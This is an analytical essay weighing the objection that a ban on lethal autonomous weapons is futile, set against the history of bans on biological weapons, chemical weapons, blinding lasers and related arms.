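# The objection that autonomous weapons are inevitable and that a ban cannot work

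## What the objection claims, who makes it and how Russell answers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed a treaty on such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General urged them to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that most governments have called for regulation. Campaign groups want a pre-emptive ban, imposed before the weapons are in wide use. Opponents have long argued that armies will build autonomous weapons even if a treaty prohibits them. They say a ban would either fail outright or restrict only the governments that honour it.

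### The weapons and the Geneva talks

The US Defense Department used nearly the same definition in a directive of November 2012. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent advocate of a ban, explains it through a chess program in his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The programmers do not choose the program's moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Likewise, whoever launches an autonomous weapon cannot know what its camera will pick up, or exactly what it will hit. The definition excludes drones that a pilot flies and fires by radio. Some weapons are harder to classify. Russell counts anti-missile systems as autonomous but not lethal, because they shoot at missiles, not people. The Arms Control Association, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree, from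 the many guided missiles that fly at a target a person has picked to Israel's Harpy drone, which can circle for hours and search for enemy radars to destroy.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Separate agreements attached to the treaty, called protocols, cover particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016. At the last of these, according to Communications of the ACM, 94 states agreed to recommend a Group of Governmental Experts, which has usually met twice a year since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. Russell wrote in 2022 that the United States and Russia had together prevented any discussion of a binding instrument. The UN General Assembly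 does not need unanimity, and Vision of Humanity reports that 156 states voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025, with the United States, Russia and Israel against and China abstaining. In *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*, Overton (2026) counts thirteen years of UN talks that have produced no binding rules.

### Five claims inside one objection

People who call a ban hopeless usually have several things in mind at once:

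- Automation advances in small steps, and nobody can uninvent it.
- States will not give up a military advantage.
- Nobody can detect a state that cheats.
- Non-state actors, such as armed groups and criminals, will ignore a treaty.
- The leading military powers will not sign.

These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. For instance, chemists still know how to make poison gas, but we can't infer from that how often armies use it.

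The argument reached a wide public in July 2015, when Russell and others published an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Russell counts 4,667 AI researchers among its signatories. Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, replied that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing", in a passage that Gizmodo quotes in *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. His main reason was commercial demand. Customers want delivery drones with longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads, and armies want the same features. Ackerman also thought robots differed from chemical and biological weapons because nearly anyone can buy the parts. This is the problem of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* sided with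 Ackerman on much of this but remarked that futility "isn't really an argument against a ban". That seems right as far as it goes, since a treaty that had no effect would do little harm beyond taking up diplomats' time.

The futility of a ban counts against it only if the ban would also harm someone. Thomas Callender, then a defence researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that it would in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017). He called a ban "symbolic at best" and said it would leave the lawful nations that kept it without the means to defend their citizens against rogue states and non-state actors, who would build the weapons anyway. He pointed out that Amazon already sold small quadcopters able to fly preprogrammed routes and that the iPhone X already recognised faces. He wanted governments to apply the existing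 law of armed conflict to the new systems instead of banning them.

The same argument is still being made in 2026, often more diplomatically. Michael Horowitz, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned in February that talks on binding rules risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". China, Israel, Russia and the United States had just refused to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In November a report by the news agency AFP, carried by Gulf News as *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), called the spread of the weapons inevitable and the incentive for major powers too strong. It also quoted Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, of the French defence ministry's AI agency, who expects autonomy to become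 a battlefield reality "very quickly". Yet his government renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons and permits only partially autonomous ones, which shows that expecting autonomy to spread is compatible with supporting limits on it.

### Anderson and Waxman's version

Law professors Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia made the strongest case for this objection in 2013. Their essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, bases its argument more on how engineers work than on the wickedness of states.

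They imagine infantry securing a town with small armed robots as scouts. At first a robot looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. Later still the robot fires without asking, and refers the decision to a human only when it estimates civilian harm above a set level. Each change can look like a modest improvement that keeps soldiers safer. Nobody has to decide to build an autonomous weapon, and there is no obvious step at which a treaty could forbid one.

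The radio link between operator and robot, which Anderson and Waxman mention, gives armies another reason to adopt autonomy, because an adversary can jam or hack it. One remedy is to cut the link and let the robot run on its own programming. Effective jamming therefore gives an advantage to whoever can field a weapon that needs no radio, even if neither side wanted autonomy to begin with. The need for speed also favours autonomy. Ships already rely on automatic defences against incoming missiles because a crew cannot react in time to several at once, and Anderson and Waxman expect fighter aircraft to meet the same limit. They also expect someone to build and sell a crude system that shoots at whoever is shooting and takes no account of civilians nearby. Such a weapon is much easier to make than a lawful one, and armies that face it may want faster automatic defences of their own.

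When Anderson and Waxman call autonomous weapons inevitable, they mean that automation is coming to cars, financial trading and the care of the elderly, and that weapons will not be exempt. They insist that this is "not a veiled threat in the guise of a prediction", though a reader might well suspect one, since a forecast that everybody will arm is convenient for a country that intends to. They expect real autonomy in weapons to stay rare for the foreseeable future, and they think sensible regulation is both possible and desirable.

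They read history as mostly discouraging for a ban. When a new weapon gives one side a great advantage, others who think they can benefit tend to adopt it. Legal prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded in this way, leaving a set of rules for their use. But they grant that the ban on poison gas held through the twentieth century "with very considerable effectiveness". They call the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines an exception, but acknowledge that many people regard it as a success. Calling autonomous weapons inevitable therefore does not settle whether a ban would fail, because that depends on whether they are more like submarines or more like poison gas.

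Anderson and Waxman give several reasons why a treaty would fail in this case. The states most likely to build the weapons would not feel bound by it. Governments that did want a ban could not agree on its scope, because the human role shrinks gradually, with no clear point at which it ends. Even with an agreed definition, parties would be tempted to defect, especially where the underlying technology is civilian. Anderson and Waxman also object on moral grounds that autonomous weapons may one day spare more civilians than soldiers do, and a ban on development would prevent anyone from finding out. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a short piece from October 2013, they called a pre-emptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous".

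They want norms to develop slowly under existing law instead. That law requires armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. States are also expected to review new weapons before fielding them. They think Washington should work out detailed standards through its own reviews, be less secretive about those reviews, and promote the standards to allies and then to others. Early systems might follow hard rules, such as a rule against firing when any human is within a given distance of the target.

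This programme is more like a treaty than its proponents acknowledge. They hope that shared norms will "raise the political and diplomatic costs" for adversaries who flout them, but a treaty with wide membership may do the same. A rule about distance from the nearest human could be written into a treaty protocol as easily as into a Pentagon manual. Their stronger argument is that a text diplomats fix too early may soon be out of date. The refusal of leading powers to sign is a problem for informal norms as well as for treaties. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* reports that fifty countries endorsed an American political declaration on military AI after its release in November 2023. But the United States, China, Russia and Israel turned down the same kind of declaration in Spain.

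### The replies of Russell and O'Connell

In 2015 Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, attacked the open letter's proposal as "unrealistic and dangerous". The physicist Max Tegmark drew attention to Wallace's piece in *Wallace defends AI weapons* and wrote a reply with Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh. They disagreed with Wallace's arguments but welcomed open discussion of them. In his 2022 essay, Russell cites the bans on chemical and biological weapons as precedents and calls them "quite effective".

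Precedent works against the general form of the objection. There is always some state that might cheat and some armed group that will not sign. If that were reason enough to reject a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would also have been reason enough to reject the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, which few governments propose to repeal. This reply depends on those treaties having done some good and on the cases being alike. Ackerman had already denied that they are alike, arguing that a robot is much easier to build. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the same appeal to precedent in 2026 and added the example of blinding lasers, on which states acted before the weapon had spread.

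By 2015, when he addressed the CCW, Russell had concluded that moral argument alone would not move the governments that mattered, so his own case rests more on their self-interest. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and since none needs a human supervisor, one buyer could launch them all together. Cheap weapons of mass destruction are bad for a country that is already strong, because they give its weaker enemies a power they could not otherwise afford. Russell cites Richard Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. If Russell is right, the claim that states never give up an advantage does not apply here, because autonomous weapons give the leading powers no advantage in the long run. The American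 and British delegations in Geneva were not persuaded, and Russell suspects that they saw a need to stay ahead of any enemy who would develop such weapons.

Russell also has doubts about a partial ban. In 2019 he joined a small group of advocates and opponents of a ban who considered prohibiting only small anti-personnel weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Inspectors could check a drone's weight more easily than its degree of autonomy, which is largely a matter of software. The rule might also win the major powers' signatures, because they could keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. But Russell expects manufacturers to press constantly against the limit and thinks a black market is likely. He also credits part of the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to their moral simplicity, which a weight limit would lack.

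Mary Ellen O'Connell, a professor of law at the University of Notre Dame, answers the claim of inevitability differently in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023). She writes that the argument that a ban is pointless is as old as weapons research, and that it helped persuade states to accept the bombing of undefended cities from newly invented aeroplanes. If states adopt a ban and some deploy the weapons anyway, she argues, "they will be lawbreakers", and the novelty of the machine will not excuse them. In her view, existing law on the right to life and on killing in war already forbids these weapons, and an express ban would make that plain to the engineers who build them and the officials who buy them. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times in 2026, add that an adversary's conduct does not release a state from its own obligations.

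O'Connell argues convincingly that the forecast excuses no one. The argument is weaker against the forecast itself, since people who break the law can still have autonomous weapons. The aeroplane is an awkward example for both camps. Anderson and Waxman cite it to show that prohibitions give way to useful weapons, while O'Connell cites it to show that expecting prohibitions to fail helps make them fail.

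### An invented example

Tsagas (2026), in *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI*, blames the deadlock partly on the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by defecting although both lose when both defect. In a simple example, two states, A and B, each choose either to abstain from autonomous weapons or to arm. The invented numbers show how well each state fares, with A's result first.

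| | B abstains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without a treaty, A does better by arming, whether B refrains (4 instead of 3) or arms (1 instead of 0). The same holds for B, so both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining.

Under a ban that both sides have signed, inspectors, spies or journalists catch a lone cheat with probability *p*, and the cheat then loses *F* through sanctions, lost allies or disgrace. If B abstains, A gets an average of 4 − *pF* by cheating and 3 by abstaining, so A does at least as well by abstaining only when *pF* is at least 1. A ban can therefore work even if detection is poor, but the penalty must be heavier. A penalty of 2 is enough when the chance of detection is one in two, but it has to be 10 when the chance is one in ten.

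So far A has been certain that B will abstain. Now let *q* be the probability A gives to B abstaining, and let the penalty fall only on a lone cheat. Abstaining then brings 3*q* on average, arming brings *q*(4 − *pF*) + (1 − *q*), and the condition for abstaining becomes *qpF* ≥ 1. If A thinks B is as likely to arm as not, *pF* must reach 2, twice the earlier figure. A government that believes autonomous weapons are inevitable has a low *q*, which gives it a reason to arm that it would lack if it trusted its rival, so the belief can help to bring about what it predicts. In a passage that appears in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, the signatories of the open letter also called an arms race "virtually inevitable", but on the condition that a major military power pushes ahead.

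The claim that nobody can detect cheating implies that *p* is low, and so does much of the claim about small steps. When a veto can be switched on or off in software, an inspector who examines the drone from outside learns little, and parties who cannot agree on what counts as a breach are unlikely to catch one. The claim that nobody can uninvent the technology does not affect the example, which already assumes that both states can arm whenever they like.

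The claim that states will not give up an advantage is about the payoffs. If a lone cheat got 6 instead of 4, *pF* would have to reach 3. In practice it is often also a claim about *F*. According to a Computer Weekly article, plenty of states violate humanitarian treaties "with little consequence", and a strong state at war may have little to fear if nobody dares to impose the penalty. Russell's argument about cheap weapons counts against the claim, because it implies that the cheat can expect to keep less of the advantage once others copy the weapon.

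The model does not cover two of the claims. A power that never signs has accepted no obligation, so the only part of *F* that can affect it is stigma, the disgrace attached to the weapon. Non-state actors are not players in the model, and a treaty can affect armed groups only indirectly, through what states manufacture, sell and fail to guard. Better inspections would do little about non-signatories or armed groups.

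### What it means for a ban to work

The two sides often measure success differently. By the strictest standard, a ban works only if nobody has the weapon. Ackerman assumed something like this when he said that no one could prevent autonomous weapons from existing. A ban on any dual-use technology will almost certainly fail that standard. By a second standard, a ban works if few use the weapon, even if some states keep stocks of it or the means to make it. Anderson and Waxman must be using this standard when they call the ban on gas effective, since armies did use gas in the twentieth century.

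The third standard requires only that the weapon be used less than it would have been without the ban. A treaty can meet it even if some parties cheat and some powers stay out. It is also the hardest standard to check, because one has to estimate what states would have done without the treaty. That estimate can be based on their conduct before the treaty, the reasons their officials gave at the time, or what happened to similar weapons that no treaty covered.

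## Biological and chemical weapons

Russell's two main precedents are the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and the ban on chemical weapons, which has a permanent inspectorate. If detection matters as much as opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons suppose, the chemical weapons treaty should have a much better record.

### Biological weapons

The American case against biological weapons began with how cheap they were. In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist then advising the government on arms control, visited the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and asked why it was making anthrax spores. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that his guide said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because a "super cheap strategic weapon" would mainly help America's weaker enemies.

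Meselson helped to organise a petition to President Johnson. By February 1967 more than 5,000 scientists had signed it, including seventeen Nobel laureates, according to the press release *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967). They warned that chemical and biological weapons could become far cheaper and easier to make than nuclear ones, and so give more nations the means of mass destruction. Russell cites this warning in Issues in Science and Technology as a forerunner of his own, similar argument about small drones. The scientists asked for a clear policy of not using gas or germs first and a high-level study of how to strengthen the existing restraints, which was less than a ban. They also criticised the use of herbicides and "non-lethal" chemical weapons in Vietnam, as Johnson's science adviser told him in a memorandum (Hornig (1967), in *Scientists'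 Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*). Johnson did not change the policy in response to the petition.

Richard Nixon changed American policy on biological weapons in his first year in office. He asked his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to review the programme, and Kissinger consulted Meselson, whom he knew from Harvard. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), which is not a neutral source, reports that the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the country did not need the weapons. Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969 and renounced toxins the following February. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a book review by the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker, says that 25 years of work had only just produced a usable arsenal. The government destroyed the arsenal within about three years and kept only defensive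 research.

The United States gave up a weapon that worked while its main rival had one too. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes both superpowers as having advanced capabilities by the late 1960s. But Nixon was not giving up much. Germs take days to act and drift with the wind, which makes it hard to plan an attack around them. The United States also kept its nuclear weapons, and the speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that he would use those to answer a germ attack. Nixon acted before there was a treaty, so his decision cannot be credited to one.

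The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, along with the means to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects another can consult it, or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since the late 1980s, parties have agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many send none.

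The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then broke it on a large scale. At about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people. Biopreparat prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. In April 1979, a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, leaked anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant, but Meselson found the meat explanation plausible for years. In 1992, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in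 a narrow strip reaching about four kilometres downwind of the plant. Livestock had died up to fifty kilometres away. The team thought that less than a gram of spores might have caused all these deaths.

Soviet leaders had little reason to fear detection, since it had taken thirteen years to establish what killed dozens of people in a large city. They also expected the Americans to cheat, which gave them a reason to do the same. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick and assumed that the American programme continued in secret. Other countries cheated on a smaller scale. South Africa ran a covert programme in the 1980s while a party to the treaty. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, filled bombs and warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them.

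An organiser of the 2015 open letter wrote in The Conversation that the UN had "very successfully banned biological weapons". That is fair if success means that the weapons aren't used, since no government is known to have attacked another country with germs since 1975, but too generous if it means that nobody has them. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, gives the Biological Weapons Convention a major part of the credit for preventing the spread that many people feared. The convention probably deserves some credit, but armies had doubts about these weapons before it existed, and nobody can say how many states would have built them without it.

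According to Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban ‘Killer Robots’?*, Russell also argued in 2019 that the convention had let biologists work on defences against germ warfare without fear that somebody would use their results for an attack. He argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would likewise make AI researchers more willing to work on systems that protect soldiers. He thought that Google's staff might have objected less to Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, if a treaty had assured them that their work would not end up in autonomous weapons. The article replies that the convention's assurance held in the United States, but that the Soviet Union massively violated the convention through its Biopreparat programme.

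This reply does not refute Russell's point about American scientists, but it shows that the same permission for defensive work can provide cover for a weapons programme elsewhere. The biologist George Wald made a related objection to American research. In *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*, he argued that in germ warfare "defense and offense go hand in hand", because no nation would release a disease before immunising its own people. A rival may thus see a vaccine programme as preparation for an attack. This problem is likely to be worse with AI. Russell's own example of a protective technology is ATLAS, an army system that helps soldiers aim but leaves the firing to them, and it is closer to an autonomous weapon than a vaccine is to a bomb.

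Governments have tried to add verification to the convention, which took effect half a century ago. They negotiated a binding protocol through the later 1990s, but the talks stopped in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when they created a working group. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. Its chair had a first collated draft at the August 2025 session. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, including most of a list of what later talks on verification might cover. They still disagreed about whether any resulting arrangements could be "legally binding", a term the American delegation had questioned. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the group decides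 by consensus. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group on 7 December 2026, as its last scheduled session opened, that the convention still had no way to verify compliance.

### Chemical weapons

The first modern ban on gas was pre-emptive, and it failed. At The Hague in 1899, most of the major powers, though not the United States, promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, but the declaration included no inspections or penalties. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine into the French lines. A cylinder is not a projectile, so German officials could claim to have kept to the wording. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the wording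 plainly covered. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million. People who think a ban will collapse at its first serious test can cite this case as evidence.

Governments tried again in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons. States could still make and store these weapons, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation, so for those states the protocol was only a promise not to use them first. Nobody checked compliance. Italy, a party to the protocol, sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. Breaking Defense understates this record by naming only "rogue states like Syria and Iraq" as users since the First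 World War.

Still, the armies fighting each other in Europe from 1939 to 1945 hardly used gas on the battlefield, although they held large stocks and Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked. (Germany was murdering vast numbers of people with gas in its camps.) The usual explanation is fear of retaliation. Churchill warned in 1942 that if Germany gassed Soviet troops, Britain would gas German cities, and Roosevelt issued a similar threat the next year. The victims of Italy and Japan, by contrast, could not retaliate.

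In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that fear of retaliation does not fully explain why gas was not used, since it did not stop the bombing of cities, for which both sides could also retaliate. He argues that repeated prohibitions, including the broken ones, had given gas a stigma that set it apart from other weapons. A leader who wanted to use it therefore needed a special justification, and officers had prepared for it without much enthusiasm. The Pacific war partly supports him. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas, yet the United States did not use it on Iwo Jima, where nearly 7,000 Americans died. But American planners did consider gas for the invasion of Japan, and no one can know whether the taboo would have survived that campaign.

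Deterrence and stigma probably worked together. A threat to retaliate works only if both sides recognise the same line, and they recognised the line against gas partly because governments had spent decades condemning its use. If that is right, the failed declaration of 1899 did some good later, a kind of benefit that opponents of bans usually leave out. But stigma alone did not protect the Ethiopians, who could not threaten to retaliate in kind.

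The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans production and possession as well as use, and requires owners to destroy their stocks. It defines chemical weapons by purpose. As Chemistry World explains, any toxic chemical used to cause death or harm in war counts as one, so waterworks can still buy chlorine. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

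The treaty also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which now has 193 member states. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors visit both. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Irakli Beridze, a former OPCW official, told Breaking Defense that the treaty would not work without the participation of the chemical industry, which was reluctant at first. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, with about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared agents in July 2023. Both missed the 2012 deadline. A ban on autonomous weapons could not achieve a much better result for declared weapons.

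Syria shows that governments can leave weapons out of their declarations. In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American estimate. After the United States threatened air strikes, Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept or rebuilt part of its arsenal. Its forces killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and 43 with chlorine at Douma in 2018, and international investigators attributed both attacks to them. American missiles struck Syria after each attack. When Russia vetoed the renewal of one investigation, a majority of OPCW members voted to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria was penalised for using chemical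 weapons, but the penalties came late and did not stop it from using them again.

Russia is the harder case, because it is a nuclear power and few governments can punish it. *Ukraine war* (South China Morning Post) reports that in May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainians out of fortified positions. OPCW laboratories have confirmed a milder substance, the tear gas CS, in samples from the front. *Ukraine* (French Foreign Ministry, 2025) lists three incidents from October 2024 that the OPCW's second report covered. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) describes allegations that Russian troops have thrown gas grenades into shelters to force soldiers into the open, where conventional weapons can kill them.

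In July of that year, Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW that it had recorded more than 9,905 cases between February 2023 and June 2025 and that 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care. By November 2026 its total had passed 14,000. If the two figures are comparable, the average fell from roughly 340 cases a month up to mid-2025 to roughly 250 a month since, so the practice may have slowed, but it hasn't ended. Almost all of these cases are known only from Ukraine's own reports.

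One of these allegations now has more evidence behind it. Ukraine's latest report, circulated on 17 November 2026, covers a single grenade that Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped into a trench in September 2024. Laboratories approved by the OPCW found CS, a tear gas, in samples from the scene, Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) reports, and the organisation accepted how Ukraine had gathered its evidence. Investigators also found a video of the drop on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) calls this the first investigation to tie the gas to Russia's military. Russia's envoy answered that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026).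 Moscow denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. But a British minister, in UK Defence Journal's *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*, refers to Russia's public admission that it has used riot control agents at the front.

On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW identify the perpetrators. In July, Britain had sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent Novichok and the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)). None of this has stopped the use of the grenades. Investigators can detect the gas and, with more difficulty, identify who used it, but other governments have not punished its use severely enough to end it.

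The war in Ukraine suggests that the ban is least secure in its rule on irritants, which Russell uses as his example of the ban's moral simplicity. Tear gas seems minor beside artillery, and any police force can buy it. There is no comparable public evidence of nerve agents at the front, although the Novichok poisonings indicate that Russia can make them. The ban may still be preventing the use of the worst chemicals, or Russian commanders may see no use for them in trenches that their own men hope to occupy.

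### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s, is a good test of the claim that armed groups will ignore a treaty. It had money, trained scientists and no interest in international law. It sprayed botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo but apparently made nobody seriously ill. The toxin did not work, and the anthrax came from a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine.

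The sect had more success with sarin. It built a factory for an estimated $30 million, and although the plant never came close to its planned output, the sect's chemists made enough for attacks that killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Thousands more went to hospital.

Aum Shinrikyo's attacks confirm that such groups ignore treaties. The difficulty of making and spreading the agents limited the deaths. Treaties helped little, since the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and Japan's police were slow to act on complaints about the sect's factory. The convention now requires its members to make private production of chemical weapons a crime and to track certain ingredients, which might have exposed Aum sooner. Autonomous drones don't present the same technical difficulty, because a group can buy most of the parts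 ready-made. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, told Breaking Defense that a country or an individual might manage to build a few hundred lethal mini-drones, but that nobody could hide the building of millions. A treaty could help prevent production on that scale. It would do much less to stop a group from building a few hundred drones, which could kill more people than Aum did.

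### How far autonomous weapons resemble germs and gas

Biological weapons are the closest parallel in price. Meselson's argument applies almost unchanged to Russell's container of a million small drones, but not to an autonomous submarine, which few states could afford. Strong states therefore have a selfish reason to ban the small weapons that does not apply to the large ones.

Biological and chemical weapons differ from autonomous ones mainly in their military usefulness. Soldiers distrusted germs, and gas blew back on the troops who released it and did little to an enemy in masks. Autonomous drones are more attractive to armies because they do not depend on a radio link. Bans on weapons that armies half wanted to give up are therefore weak evidence that a ban would work on a weapon they want badly. The use of tear gas in Ukraine supports this, since a party to the treaty apparently went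 back to an irritant once trench warfare had made it useful again.

All three technologies are dual-use, but the chemical treaty shows that a ban can still work. Industry uses chlorine in large quantities, yet governments outlawed its use as a weapon by defining the offence by purpose and involving chemical companies. Beridze thought drone makers could reach a similar consensus, but only after years of work. However, a drone maker may need only new software to turn a piloted weapon into an autonomous one.

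Gas leaves residues in soil and grenade fragments that a laboratory can identify weeks later, but the victims of a drone strike can seldom tell whether a person approved it. In that respect autonomous weapons are more like biological weapons, because whether possessing a germ breaches the ban can depend on its owner's intent. Large swarms are easier to judge. Scharre pointed out that no staff of operators could approve a million targets one by one, so an inspector who found a million armed mini-drones could conclude that they were autonomous without reading their code. Beridze expected their production to be easier to hide than a chemical plant, partly because it does not smell, but he thought investigators might trace it through orders for parts. A treaty may therefore be best able to police the mass production of small, cheap drones, which are also the ones strong states have most reason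 to fear.

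## Blinding lasers, submarines and landmines

Blinding lasers, submarines and landmines were each useful to some army or navy, so they are a better test than biological and chemical weapons of whether a ban can hold when militaries want the weapon.

### Blinding lasers

A laser far too weak to damage a tank can silently burn a soldier's retina in a fraction of a second. By the early 1990s American companies had built several such weapons, including the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the portable Dazer and Cobra. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on these systems by 1995 without fully fielding one, though two Stingrays went to the Gulf War. In 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco offered a tripod-mounted laser, the ZM-87, for sale at an exhibition and advertised that it could "injure or dizzy" eyes.

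The United States opposed any restriction for years, then reversed its position within weeks. On 31 August 1995 the military ordered the first fifty combat units of a portable laser, under a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day the Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled the programme on 5 October, and on 13 October the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers.

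The protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. But it exempts blinding that is a side effect of a lawful use, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. States may still develop and own blinding lasers, and no inspectors check on them. Lasers that kill people also remain lawful, an oddity that Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* criticises at length.

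Within three weeks, an American army lawyer had tried to narrow the ban further. In a memorandum that Peters describes, he interpreted the protocol as covering only the mass blinding of troops, not the blinding of individual soldiers. William Perry, the defence secretary, rejected that interpretation the following May.

### The protocol as a precedent

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates from November 2015, presented the protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, for which the organisation campaigns. Many of the arguments now made about autonomous weapons had come up in the laser talks. The ICRC had warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists. Experts at a meeting in 1991 thought that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch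 believes this prospect helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had it, which is roughly what Russell now argues about small drones. Governments had also worried that a ban would hold back useful lasers, but lasers for bomb guidance and eye surgery have flourished since.

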